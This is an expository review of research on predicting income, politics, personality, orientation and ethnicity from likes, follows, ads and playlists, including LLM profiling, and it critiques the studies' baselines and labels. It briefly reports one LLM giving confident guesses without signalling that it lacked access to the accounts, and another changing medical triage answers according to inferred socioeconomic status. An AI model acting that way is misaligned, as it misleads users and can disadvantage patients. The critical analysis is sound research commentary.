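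Likes that are weak clues individually can add up to a stronger prediction. For example, if a page is twice as popular among Democrats as among Republicans, a like for it doubles the odds that the user is a Democrat. Five such likes would multiply the odds by 32 if they were independent. They rarely are, because someone who likes one country singer will probably like others, so each additional like adds less information.

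This would also explain why additional likes help less and less. Kosinski and colleagues predicted gender, age and the personality trait openness for 500 users with at least 300 Likes each, using random selections of 1 to 300 of those Likes. Even one Like did somewhat better than guessing, and accuracy kept rising with more Likes, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Culotta and colleagues found a similar pattern on Twitter, where using ten follows gave most of the accuracy of using 200.

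Users who avoid liking revealing pages gain limited protection, because the model can infer the trait from harmless ones. The evidence about any one person may also be weak. Half of the volunteers had 68 Likes or fewer, and most of what they liked would also have appealed to many people without the trait.

### Later studies and meta-analyses

Researchers have since repeated this kind of prediction many times. The systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* found 327 studies published by October 2018 that predicted at least one demographic attribute from online traces.

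The 2013 results for ethnicity, gender and politics have held up well, including on another platform. In *Social world knowledge*, Lotan and Minkov (2023) predicted these traits from the accounts that people follow on Twitter. They first placed about 200,000 popular accounts on a set of numerical scales, based on which accounts 1.3 million users tended to follow together. They then described each labelled user by the average position of the accounts that user followed, fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the labelled users and tested it on the rest. The AUCs were 0.95 for ethnicity, 0.89 for gender and 0.80 for party, close to the 2013 Facebook figures of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.85.

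Personality is harder to predict. Most research on it measures the *Big Five*: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Applying Deep Machine Learning for psycho-demographic profiling of Internet users* (2017) reports that likes predicted age, gender and political views well but gave "poor prediction accuracy" for almost all of the Big Five. A simple neural network gave better results than deeper ones.

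Several *meta-analyses*, which pool the results of many studies, agree closely on the size of the link:

| Meta-analysis | Data | Trait | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* | Several platforms | Big Five | 0.29 to 0.40, depending on the trait |
| Settanni, Azucar and Marengo (2018), in *Predicting Individual Characteristics from Digital Traces on Social Media* | Several platforms | Personality | 0.34 |
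| Same | Several platforms | Psychological well-being | 0.37 |
| Same | Several platforms | Intelligence (three studies) | 0.29 |
| Marengo and Montag (2020), in *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* | Facebook | Big Five | 0.34 |

A correlation of 0.34 means that the predictions account for about 12% of the variation in test scores. These averages include studies of posts, pictures and activity counts as well as likes. Marengo and Montag found no significant difference between studies that used likes and those that did not. Combining several types of data or adding demographic facts such as age and gender improved accuracy.

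The meta-analyses draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Of the 23 studies that Marengo and Montag pooled, 17 used data from one group of volunteers, collected by the myPersonality project. All four studies that relied on likes alone were among these 17, yet their average correlations across the five traits ranged from 0.21 to 0.43. Marengo and Montag also used only the best model for each trait from each study, which probably makes their average somewhat too high.

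Marengo and Settanni (2024) studied a slightly different question with other volunteers in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*. They collected ten years of page likes from 601 Italian Facebook users and sorted the pages into 20 topics. Open people liked more pages about art and culture, extraverts liked more pages for nightclubs and restaurants, and conscientious people liked fewer pages overall. The correlations were mostly stable over the decade, but even the clearest were only about 0.10 to 0.15. Each is for a single topic, so a model combining all the topics could do better. Agreeableness and emotional stability had no notable link to any topic.

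The 2013 study's much stronger claim about openness, that a person's likes are roughly as informative as their score on a personality test, depends largely on the test being unreliable. Predictions from likes had a correlation of 0.43 with test scores, while people who took the test twice had a correlation of only 0.50 between their two scores. By comparison, the very short questionnaire that Marengo and Settanni used has an expected correlation of 0.79 to 0.90 between repeated tests, and Marengo and Montag put the usual agreement between different short tests of the same trait at about 0.75. Marengo and Montag conclude that such predictions may be useful for describing groups but not for assessing individuals.

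### Income

Of the parts of socioeconomic status, income has the best direct test of prediction from likes. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used a survey from early 2015 that asked American Facebook users for their total income in the previous year. The 2,623 people in the final sample had also shared their page likes and the text of their posts. They had an average of 822 likes each, far more than the 2013 volunteers, so a shortage of data cannot explain weak results.

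The researchers compressed the likes to 300 components and the words and phrases in the posts to 700, then predicted the logarithm of income with a regression that keeps weights small. Using the logarithm stops a few very high earners from dominating the results. In ten-fold cross-validation, the correlation between predicted and actual income was 0.27 from likes, 0.41 from posts and 0.43 from both.

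The correlation of 0.27 for likes is compatible with the 0.188 that He and Tsvetkova found in their small Twitter survey, and much more precise, but it is still weak. If predictions and the logarithm of income both roughly follow bell curves, then of two random people, the one with the higher predicted income actually earns more about 59% of the time.

Matz and colleagues then asked a question that most studies in this field leave out: how much do likes add to facts that an analyst might already have? They predicted income from ordinary survey answers, and then added the Facebook data:

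| Known about the person | Alone | With likes | With posts | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | – | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Industry | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Typical income in their zip code | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Age, gender and ethnicity | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| All of these socio-demographic facts | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

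The most important result is in the last row, where adding hundreds of likes per person to all the socio-demographic facts left the correlation unchanged at 0.42. Education alone, a single survey question, predicted income slightly better than all of a person's likes.

This is probably because likes reveal income mostly through the other facts. They are good at indicating whether someone is young or old, male or female, black or white, and moderately good at indicating education. Those traits are related to income, so likes improve the predictions of a model that has no other data. Once the model has the facts themselves, the likes add little. If two women have the same age, ethnicity and education, work in the same industry and live in the same zip code, their likes wouldn't help much in predicting which one earns more.

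The sample was modest for a model with 300 components, so a larger one might reveal that likes add a little information about income. But the same sample was large enough to detect a contribution from posts, which raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.48.

Matz and colleagues' main claim is that Facebook data predicted income about as well as a full socio-demographic profile did (0.43 against 0.42). The 0.43 is for likes and posts combined, and posts alone reached 0.41. Someone who can see only a person's likes would predict income much less accurately.

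Matz and colleagues judge their predictions accurate enough for targeted advertising, where average results matter, but not for negotiating a salary. Their model could distinguish very low earners from very high earners, but not someone earning $70,000 from someone earning $75,000. An employer with an applicant's CV would have little use for their likes, since the CV usually gives their education and industry.

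Lotan and Minkov's Twitter model seems to do better, with an AUC of 0.73 for whether a user earned more than $35,000, but its income labels were crowd workers' guesses based on each user's public profile and tweets. A model can score well on such labels by matching what strangers assume about, say, readers of *The Economist*, even if they are wrong.

### Why party choice is easier to predict

Likes are much more useful for predicting how people vote. In *Parsimonious data* (2017), Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues tested this in Denmark, where nine parties sat in parliament. They asked a sample of Danes which party they would vote for and, for those who agreed, matched the answers to their public likes on posts by parties and politicians over two years. The main analysis covered 659 people who had liked at least one such post.

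Each person's most recent political like alone identified the right party 43.9% of the time. A model based on 19 survey items, including demographic facts, political values and opinions on current issues, was right 35.8% of the time. Picking one of nine parties at random would be right 11% of the time, although always picking the most popular party would do better.

Using all of a person's political likes raised accuracy to 60.9%, and accuracy reached 70.8% among the 468 people with at least seven such likes. For the 153 of them who gave at least 80% of their political likes to one party, predicting that party was correct 91% of the time.

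Adding the survey answers to the likes raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.0%, a difference within the margin of error. For income, by contrast, likes added nothing to what a survey could establish. Kristensen and colleagues caution that their combined model had more weights to set than there were people in the sample, so a larger study might find that the survey helps more.

The main reason for the contrast is that a political like comes close to stating the trait. People mostly like a politician's post because they agree with it, and voting for that politician's party expresses the same preference. No like indicates income as directly. People can like a luxury hotel because they stay there, hope to stay there or enjoy the photographs.

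Political pages also divide people by ideology more sharply than most other pages do. *What's Not to Like?* (Praet, Guess and colleagues, 2022) combined survey answers with the page likes of more than 1,200 Americans to measure how ideologically similar each page's fans were. Opinion leaders, partisan news sources and pages about religion or identity drew like-minded audiences, while sports, food and music pages mostly did not. A model can therefore get much of the information it needs to predict party from a few revealing pages, but to predict income it has to rely on pages about shops, singers and jokes that people of all incomes like.

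The advantage is smaller for people who take little interest in politics. Praet and colleagues found that people who followed political news closely and held strong views were the most likely to like pages with one-sided audiences, even outside politics. The Danish method tends to exclude less engaged people because it needs at least one political like, and only 23% of Danes left one during the two-year study.

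## Letting a language model judge a profile

The methods described so far require data on many people before an analyst can estimate anything about one of them. An analyst can skip collecting that data by using a *large language model* (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The analyst can give the model Dana's profile, or only her username if the model can browse the web, and ask whether her income is low, medium or high.

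### What changes without a training set

An LLM learns statistical patterns from a lot of text, much of which is about where different kinds of people shop, eat and travel. It can use these patterns to guess a trait without any labelled examples, which researchers call *zero-shot* inference. The same model can guess age, income and politics, whereas an analyst using supervised learning has to fit a separate model for each trait.

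Someone can ask an LLM to infer a trait without collecting data on people whose trait is already known, so they may never learn how often its answers are wrong. Researchers who fit a supervised model have to collect such data, so they can hold some of it back to test the model.

Skipping the training can also reduce accuracy. Yu, Símon and Wilson, in *The Neighborhood*, compared GPT-4o with a smaller language model they had trained on labelled Reddit posts. GPT-4o did slightly better on gender (76% correct against 72%) but much worse on age (41% against 66%), although they tested GPT-4o on only 100 posts. An LLM is most useful where labels are scarce. *HiCoTraj* (2025), which infers traits from records of people's movements, reports that a supervised model lost accuracy as its training data shrank, while the LLM remained competitive. But the LLM chose the correct income category, out of six,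 less than 30% of the time.

Judging a profile with a language model costs little per person. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026), a study of Facebook advertisements, estimates that its LLM was 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster than human judges.

An LLM can also give reasons, for instance that following discount stores suggests a low income. But those reasons are generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. A better check is to change one part of the input and see whether the answer changes, whereas in a regression an analyst can look up the weight of each follow.

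*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) used this approach with patients who had the same symptoms but different ZIP codes. Gemini Flash's answers changed with the ZIP code, even for neighbourhoods that are not nationally known. Claude Sonnet's and GPT-5.4-mini's answers changed with a patient's status only when the input stated it. An LLM can therefore infer a person's status and act on it during another task, without being asked to infer it.

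### Guessing from a username

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, tested how much LLMs could infer from a username on X. They created 48 accounts to represent combinations of four age groups, two genders, two political orientations and three levels of socioeconomic status. GPT-4o wrote 30 posts for each account, and research assistants published them over 15 days. X suspended 21 of the accounts, leaving 27.

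GPT-4o identified the status of 52% of the accounts correctly, compared with 45% for Llama-3-8B-Web, a small open model, and 41% for OpenAI's o3. Guessing at random among the three levels would be right 33% of the time. With only 27 accounts, GPT-4o's result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 33% to 71%, so it may have been no better than guessing.

GPT-4o had written the posts to reflect each status, and many were clichés, such as a poor child finding a hoodie at a thrift store or a rich one flying first class. Real users rarely signal their class so clearly, which made the test easier in this respect. But the accounts were new and had few posts and no real social network, so Alizadeh and colleagues treat the results as a lower bound.

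Half of the accounts each followed 25 others: news outlets, political commentators, sports and music celebrities, and lifestyle influencers. Neither OpenAI model accurately inferred status for accounts that followed nobody or for accounts without a profile picture. Follows and pictures may therefore have provided clues that the posts lacked.

The evidence for this is weak. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the followed accounts had to match the invented user's politics, so it is unclear why those accounts would reveal the user's status. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the models could use posts, replies, bios and profile pictures, but did not establish that the models could read the list of follows.

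The models even gave answers for suspended accounts, where only the name and picture were visible. They identified gender about as accurately as for active accounts, which suggests that they relied mainly on first names. Their accuracy on politics was also similar, but the two OpenAI models were right only about half the time when choosing between liberal and conservative, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

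Another model, Mistral, answered most of the questions incorrectly. When the researchers asked it to explain a choice, it replied that it could not access individual Twitter accounts. Without that follow-up question, a user would have had no sign that the answer was a guess.

### The majority baseline

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested the LLMs on real accounts, drawn from a 2018 survey of 1,901 Twitter users reported in *Cognitive reflection correlates with behavior on Twitter* (Mosleh, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021). Of those surveyed, 43% lived in the United Kingdom and 18% in the United States. For the 1,384 users whose accounts were still accessible, Alizadeh and colleagues compared the LLMs' answers with the users' self-reports. GPT-4o's accuracy on status was 88%, and o3's was 65%.

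The 88% accuracy has to be compared with the *majority baseline*, the accuracy reached by always giving the most common answer, before it can count as a breakthrough after so many weak results for status. A model needs to beat this baseline to show that it has learned something from individual profiles.

The survey asked people to choose between lower, lower-middle, middle, upper-middle and upper class. Alizadeh and colleagues merged the three middle options into one group, so a model that always answered "middle" would be right about most people. Neither they nor the main text of the original survey paper gives the number of people in each group, so the exact baseline is unknown.

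American surveys give a rough idea of it. Pew Research Center (2012) offered similar options and found that few people chose "lower class" or "upper class". Wenger's *Most Americans Consider Themselves Middle Class* cites a 2015 Pew survey in which 10% called themselves lower class and 1% upper class, leaving about 89% who chose neither. If the Twitter users were similar, answering "middle" every time would have been right slightly more often than GPT-4o and much more often than o3.

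Most of the Twitter users were not American, so the true baseline may differ, but GPT-4o's result would be impressive only if that baseline were well below 88%. Alizadeh and colleagues instead compare the results with random chance and describe accuracies above 50% as substantially better, but 50% is very easy to exceed when the same answer is correct for most people.

Comparing the two tests strengthens the suspicion:

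| Trait | GPT-4o, synthetic accounts | GPT-4o, surveyed users | o3, synthetic accounts | o3, surveyed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93% | 78% | 93% | 79% |
| Age group | 45% | 72% | 31% | 90% |
| Status | 52% | 88% | 41% | 65% |
| Politics (two options, then three) | 48% | 59% | 52% | 42% |

Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models did better on the surveyed users because older, genuine accounts contain richer clues, but this doesn't explain why accuracy on gender fell. The large gains were in age and status, where one group probably dominated the survey. The median age was 33, and a single age group covered everyone from 25 to 64. A model that usually predicts "adult" for age and "middle" for status would show the same gains without richer clues.

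On the synthetic accounts, Llama never labelled an account female, and its accuracy on status was 45% for all six ways the researchers posed the question. It most likely gave every account the same status. If so, 45% of the accounts had that status, and GPT-4o, at 52%, did only slightly better than it would have by giving every account that status.

Accuracy also varied with the wording of the question and with whether the researchers supplied a username or a link. On the surveyed users, o3's accuracy in judging status ranged from 18% to 65%, and GPT-4o's from 76% to 90%. The users' actual class was the same each time, so anyone relying on a single answer should at least check whether rewording the question changes it.

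One remedy is to calculate the F1 score for each group separately and average the results, which gives small groups as much weight as large ones. If 89% of people are in the middle group, always answering "middle" is 89% accurate but has an average F1 score of only 0.31. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of inferring young people's mental health from their online conversations, similarly separates three tests: whether predictions match what people report, whether they preserve meaningful differences between people, and whether the available evidence can support the inference at all. Calling everyone middle class would do well on the first test but fail the other two.

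### Profiles rebuilt from advertisements

Chen and colleagues report enough data to work out the baselines. They used the advertisements people saw on Facebook instead of follows. Platforms select advertisements partly according to what they have inferred about a user, so anyone who sees the advertisements can learn some of those inferences.

Australian volunteers installed a browser plugin that recorded the advertisements they saw between 2021 and 2023, and they answered a questionnaire about themselves. The analysis covered 891 people and 435,314 advertisement views. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first described each advertisement in words. It then guessed the user's traits from the advertisements in each browsing session and summarised its reasons. Finally, it made an overall guess about each user from their session summaries.

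Chen and colleagues compared the results with a baseline that always gave the most common answer in the Australian population. Their volunteers were not typical Australians, however. Only 3% preferred the Liberal–National Coalition, the baseline's answer for party, so the baseline was right just 3% of the time. The last column below instead uses the most common answer among the volunteers themselves, calculated from the study's demographic data:

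| Trait | Options | LLM | Population baseline | Majority baseline among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 75% | 36% | 64% |
| Age | 7 | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Employment | 3 | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| Education | 3 | 45% | 22% | 42% |
| Party preference | 5 | 40% | 3% | 37% |
| Income | 12 | 9% | 9% | 16% |

The advertisements clearly contained some information about age and gender. The advantage for employment was small, and for education and party it was only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the gap between the party result and the baselines, which Chen and colleagues call dramatic, comes from how unusual the volunteers were.

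For income, the LLM did worse than the majority baseline. Chen and colleagues point out that its wrong answers were often close, missing by 2.7 brackets on average, compared with 4.1 for random draws from the census. But placing every volunteer in the middle bracket, 52,000 to 64,999 Australian dollars, would miss by only 3.1, so using the advertisements reduced the average error by about a tenth. For age, using them reduced the error by about half compared with the same kind of guess, from 1.6 brackets to 0.85.

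Chen and colleagues also gave 100 browsing sessions to several LLMs and six human judges. GPT-5 identified gender correctly 76% of the time, compared with 60% for the older GPT-4o and 74% for the humans. It identified income correctly 11% of the time, compared with 14% for GPT-4o and 8.5% for the humans. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o on gender extended to income.

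### Traits inferred from playlists

Public music playlists resemble follows more than advertisements do, because users choose the contents. *From Beats to Breaches* (Cecconello, Conti and colleagues, 2026) used more than 10,000 Spotify playlists from 739 people to predict 15 traits. Its system is a supervised model rather than an LLM, so its results show what training on labelled examples can achieve with records of taste.

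The researchers described each playlist with 111 numbers, covering features such as genre, tempo and the popularity of the artists. They compared simple models with neural networks that combined all of a person's playlists, some of which also used links between playlists that shared songs. The table gives the highest average F1 score for each trait, alongside the score of what the study calls a random classifier:

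| Trait | Best model | "Random classifier" |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Country | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Economic status | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Marital status | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Occupation | at least 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Alcohol use | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Smoking | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Sport | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Paid Spotify account | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.43 | 0.11 |
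| Extraversion | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Neuroticism | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The best models beat the random classifier on every trait, often by a wide margin, but the comparison probably makes them look better than they are. Random guessing scores about 0.5 when a trait has two equally common categories and about 0.33 when it has three. The random classifier scored only 0.04 on openness and 0.20 on extraversion, which would require about 25 categories for openness and five for extraversion. That is implausible. Scores this low are more typical of a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, sometimes a rare one.

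If economic status had three categories, random guessing could score up to about 0.33, not far below the best model's 0.38. The same would apply to age, openness and agreeableness. Cecconello and colleagues' results suggest that playlists contain some information about sensitive traits, but their conclusion that playlists allow accurate inference is too strong for most of these traits. They also propose decoy playlists as a defence.

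### The missing test of follows and likes

No published study appears to have given an LLM only a person's follows or likes and compared its answers with known traits. Recent studies mostly use text. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) predicts occupation and interests from what users write. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mentions following a band as a harmless preference that can reveal private traits, but its data are online discussions.

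*Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) shows how much some of the clues contribute by giving GPT-5 progressively more of each X profile. Names alone predicted gender well but age and race poorly, and adding posts improved the predictions most. The study did not cover socioeconomic status.

The main experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closest to testing likes and follows. Participants spent at least five minutes on a simulated social network, where they could post, comment, like posts and follow other users, all of whom were artificial. GPT-4o then profiled the 218 participants who agreed to this and had usable data. It was correct 78% of the time for gender and 43% of the time for age.

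Yu and colleagues suggest that likes and follows made the inferences more accurate, because GPT-4o had scored 76% and 41% on Reddit posts. But the differences are only two percentage points, and the comparison is between different people on different sites, so it cannot show this. Participants who did more on the site rated their profiles as only slightly more accurate (rho = 0.093), and this pattern did not hold above 25 actions, apparently because some people were liking posts indiscriminately. The measure of activity also counted posts and comments, so it cannot show what likes or follows contributed.

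Newer models may well infer more from a profile than GPT-4o did. For income, though, the main limit is probably the data, since likes predicted it only weakly even in the supervised model of Matz and colleagues. An LLM has more background information about each brand or page, but that doesn't help if people with very different incomes like the same ones. A model that can browse the web could also look for the person's job title or employer. Its guess about Dana's income might then be quite good, but her three follows would have contributed little to it.

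## Checking the labels, the sample and the date

Every accuracy figure so far measures how closely a model's estimates matched a set of labels for one group of people at one time. Researchers call these labels the *ground truth*, though many are themselves estimates. To judge what a figure means for Dana, a reader needs to know where the labels came from, whether the sample included people like her, and whether the data still fit her time and country.

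### Four ways to label income

Matz and colleagues asked people directly for their total income before tax, including wages, pensions, dividends and welfare, so two people with the same job could have different labels. Nobody compared the answers with payslips or tax returns, and people may forget, round or exaggerate. The question also left out savings and a partner's earnings, so someone who reported a low income could still live comfortably. Random errors in the answers would weaken the measured correlation, so the true link between likes and income may be somewhat stronger than 0.27.

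Other researchers label each person with the average salary for their job. For *Studying User Income through Language, Behaviour and Affect in Social Media* (2015), Preoţiuc-Pietro, Volkova and colleagues searched Twitter profiles for job titles from the British government's list of occupations. Two of them read the profiles and discarded about half, such as those of a "coal miner's daughter" and a "spare time guitarist". The team sorted the remaining 5,191 users into 55 job groups and assigned each user the average British salary for their group. A model then predicted these salaries from tweets and account statistics, with a correlation of 0.633 and an average error of £9,535.

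That is much higher than the 0.41 that Matz and colleagues got from Facebook posts, but the two figures measure different things. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues' model only had to recognise the kind of job, and people who put their job in their profile probably tweet about it too. Matz and colleagues object that an accountant at a major consultancy would get the same income label as a self-employed accountant with small clients, despite being likely to earn more. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues had already argued that pay varies little within their groups, but this is hard to believe of the group labelled £50,952, which includes both quarry managers and managing directors.

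If job averages had a correlation of 0.5 with people's own incomes, and tweets were related to pay only through the job, a correlation of 0.633 with the averages would mean a correlation of only about 0.32 (0.633 × 0.5) with actual incomes.

The researchers also did not know where the users lived, so a hairdresser in Ohio would have received the British average for hairdressers, £10,793. The approach misses everyone who does not state a job. The survey *Assessing Socioeconomic Status of Twitter Users* (Ghazouani, Lancieri and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that 48% of Twitter users leave the profile description empty.

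The remaining two labels rely on where people live. Levy Abitbol, Karsai and Fleury (2019), in *Location, Occupation, and Semantics based Socioeconomic Status Inference on Twitter*, tried both on French users, along with salaries for jobs listed on LinkedIn. In each case a model used tweets and profiles to predict whether a user had high or low status:

| Label | Source of the label | Users | AUC |
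|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood income | Median income of the census area around the user's presumed home | 32,053 | 0.70 |
| Job salary | Average salary for the job on the user's LinkedIn page | 4,140 | 0.80 |
| Street images | Architects' ratings of satellite and street pictures of the presumed home | 1,000 | 0.61 |

The neighbourhood label can be wrong because the presumed home may not be a home. Levy Abitbol and colleagues assumed that each user lived at the place from which they most often sent tweets with a location attached, which could be an office. When the researchers later ran satellite pictures of 28,397 of these places through an image classifier, it marked 5,396 (19%) as non-residential. The classifier also makes mistakes, but the neighbourhood labels are probably based on many wrong addresses.

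Second, neighbours have different incomes, but the French study assigns everyone in a census area of about 2,000 inhabitants the area's median income. In Matz and colleagues' American survey, the typical income in a person's zip code correlated at only 0.21 with that person's own income. The French areas are much smaller than most zip codes, so their medians may be closer to individual incomes, but the study had no individual incomes to check this against.

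Some studies use where people go instead of where they live. Ghazouani and colleagues describe one that classified Brazilian users by the wealth of the neighbourhoods where they checked in on the app Foursquare. This method could easily misclassify a waiter who works in an expensive district.

The street images were the least reliable label. Two architects scored homes from 1 to 9, and the researchers then merged the scores into high and low. The paper reports that the architects agreed 76% of the time in one place and 81.7% in another. But Cohen's kappa was only 0.169, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The architects overused the middle of the scale, and two people who mostly give the same few scores will often agree by chance.

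Levy Abitbol and colleagues take the AUC of 0.80 as a sign that occupation is among the best indicators of status. The score may only show that occupation is easier to detect in tweets. People who link to their LinkedIn page from Twitter are likely to tweet about work, and LinkedIn's users are mostly professionals with above-average education and pay. Without the users' own incomes, nobody can tell which of the three labels was most accurate.

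### Labels for orientation, ethnicity and other traits

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* took its labels for sexual orientation from Facebook's "Interested in" field. It classed users as homosexual if they were interested only in their own sex, and as heterosexual if they were interested in the opposite sex. It had no category for bisexual people, and some users may have thought the field was about friendship.

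The bigger problem is that the test omitted or mislabelled gay men who hid their orientation. A gay man who left the field blank had no label, so he was left out of the test. If he said he was interested in women, he was labelled heterosexual, and a model that correctly identified him as gay would have been scored as wrong. The AUC of 0.88 therefore mainly describes the model's accuracy for men who were open about being gay on Facebook. The study cannot show how accurate the model would be for men who conceal it, who have the most to lose from such an estimate.

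Kosinski and colleagues assigned ethnicity labels by looking at the profile pictures of 7,000 randomly chosen users. The AUC of 0.95 therefore measures how well likes predicted the ethnicity a viewer saw in a picture, which is not always how people would describe themselves. It also covers only the users who looked black or white, leaving out the 13% whom the researchers classed as "others".

Impressions are even less reliable for traits that are harder to see. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues studied which kinds of people earn more, using models trained on crowd workers' guesses about 5,000 Twitter profiles. The workers' agreement on intelligence was barely above chance (kappa = 0.07). Users whose tweets made them seem Christian earned less than those who showed no religion, although American surveys find similar incomes in the two groups. The researchers conclude that the gap comes from which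 users seem Christian in their posts. A study that treated these labels as users' actual religion would have reported an income difference between religious groups that may not exist.

### Why one score cannot match every label

Income and education are both measures of status, but they would differ even if each were measured perfectly. In the survey that He and Tsvetkova used to check their brand scale, the two had a correlation of 0.455, so a score that ranked everyone exactly by income would have a correlation of only 0.455 with education. A score that balanced the two could have a correlation of at most about 0.85 with each, because the correlations among the score, income and education have to be mathematically consistent.

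He and Tsvetkova say they did not expect their score to match any single measure perfectly, since status combines several things. That is fair, but the score's correlations with income and education were both below 0.3. Most of the mismatch must have other causes, such as idle follows, survey errors or too few brands per person.

### Who drops out of the sample

He and Tsvetkova scored about 3.5 million users, but they started with far more:

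| Accounts that | Number left |
|---|---|
| Followed at least one brand | 191.8 million |
| Followed at least five brands | 23.6 million |
| Also had at least 100 tweets, 25 followers and a tweet in the first five months of 2020 | 4.4 million |
| Also gave no location outside the United States | 3.5 million |

Fewer than 2% of the accounts remained. Many exclusions were sensible, because the original total included bots, abandoned accounts and people in other countries. But the rules also removed real American users who follow few brands or rarely post. The study scored nobody with fewer than 100 tweets, even though follows can be used to score people who never post.

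The survey gives a better idea of how many ordinary users the method can cover. Of the 471 respondents who shared their Twitter data, 271 (58%) followed none of the 339 brands and so had no score. Another 89 followed only one or two, so one unusual follow could change their score a lot. Only 111, fewer than a quarter, followed at least three.

The sample also affects what a score means. He and Tsvetkova score users relative to others on the scale, and they cite survey evidence that American Twitter users have more education and higher incomes than the general population. Someone with an average score may therefore be better off than the average American.

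Matz and colleagues also excluded most of their participants. They began with 7,180 respondents from a paid survey panel, recruited to reflect American incomes. They removed 2,461 who failed an attention check and 516 whose Facebook account appeared more than once. Of the remaining 4,203, they removed 1,580 who had fewer than ten likes or fewer than 500 words in their posts. The final 2,623 earned somewhat less than the American population.

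The last exclusion matters most for judging an estimate about one person. More than a third of the otherwise valid respondents had too little Facebook data for the model to use. Its accuracy for them is unknown but probably lower, since predictions from likes generally improve with more likes. A company applying such a model to all its customers would have to leave many of them out or accept worse estimates than those published.

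### Ordinary users and political enthusiasts

Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, measured how testing a method on people who are unusually easy to classify affects its apparent accuracy. Earlier studies, including one by Ruths, had reported telling Democrats from Republicans with more than 90% accuracy, but mostly in tests on politicians and on users who stated their politics in their profiles.

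Cohen and Ruths tested a standard method, which used tweets and account statistics, on three groups of Americans. The first was governors and members of Congress, and the second was users who named a party or ideology in their profile. The third was meant to resemble ordinary users who sometimes mention politics. To build this group, the researchers started with 10,000 random users who did not state their politics. They selected up to ten tweets per person containing hashtags that politicians from both parties used, and had five crowd workers judge which party each person supported. They kept a user only if at least three workers agreed, which left about 3% of the 10,000.

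The last column of the table gives the majority baseline, calculated from the published group sizes:

| Group | Users | Accuracy | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 91% | 51% |
| Users who stated their politics | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| Ordinary users who mentioned politics | 262 | 68% | 60% |

The model beat the baseline by 40 percentage points for politicians but by only eight for ordinary users. The main reason seems to be that ordinary Democrats and Republicans tweet about similar things. The overlap between the two parties' topics was 37% among politicians and 61% among ordinary users.

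Some of the decline may come from the labels. Senators' parties are publicly recorded, but strangers judged the ordinary users' parties from ten tweets. If some of those judgements were wrong, some of the model's correct predictions would be counted as errors. But even these users were easier to classify than the general public, because they had said enough about politics for three strangers to agree on their party.

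Models also did poorly when Cohen and Ruths trained them on one group and tested them on another, with accuracies between 54% and 72%. (The paper's text gives 11% for one of these tests, but its table contradicts that.) This matters because researchers may be tempted to train a model on politicians, who are the easiest people to label, and apply it to everyone.

Cohen and Ruths suggest that follows might work better than tweets for people who seldom discuss politics. That is plausible, but the samples in studies of follows and likes are often limited to politically active users too. The Danish study of party choice, for example, included only people with at least one political like.

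### How estimates age

Models can become outdated because the accounts they rely on change. Within two years, 33 of the 328 brands that He and Tsvetkova had checked on Facebook no longer had usable figures, partly because some had gone bankrupt and partly because Facebook had changed its search terms. The researchers had built the brand scale from the follows of 158,441 users. By November 2022, about two and a half years after they collected this data, the follows of about 5% of those users were no longer available.

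A brand can also survive while its audience changes. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) suggest that liking the fantasy series *Game of Thrones* may have been a good sign of introversion when the show began in 2011 and a weaker one once it had a mass audience, though they did not measure this. As a rule of thumb, they expect obvious links to last longer than obscure ones, so liking a page called "Socializing" should remain a sign of extraversion. By that reasoning, the link between curly fries and intelligence would be among the first to fade.

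People also change, but their old likes stay on record. Matz and colleagues note in their income study that users rarely delete likes. A doctor may still have likes from when she was a poor student, and a model can't identify them as outdated without their dates. Old likes should cause more errors in predicting income, which can change in a month, than in predicting ethnicity or year of birth. Kosinski and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their model predicted relationship status less accurately than gender.

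Old data may have somewhat lowered the income study's correlation of 0.27. The researchers used a larger collection of Facebook profiles from 2007 to 2012 to work out how to compress the likes, then applied the result to people surveyed in 2015. Pages that appeared after 2012 therefore probably contributed little or nothing.

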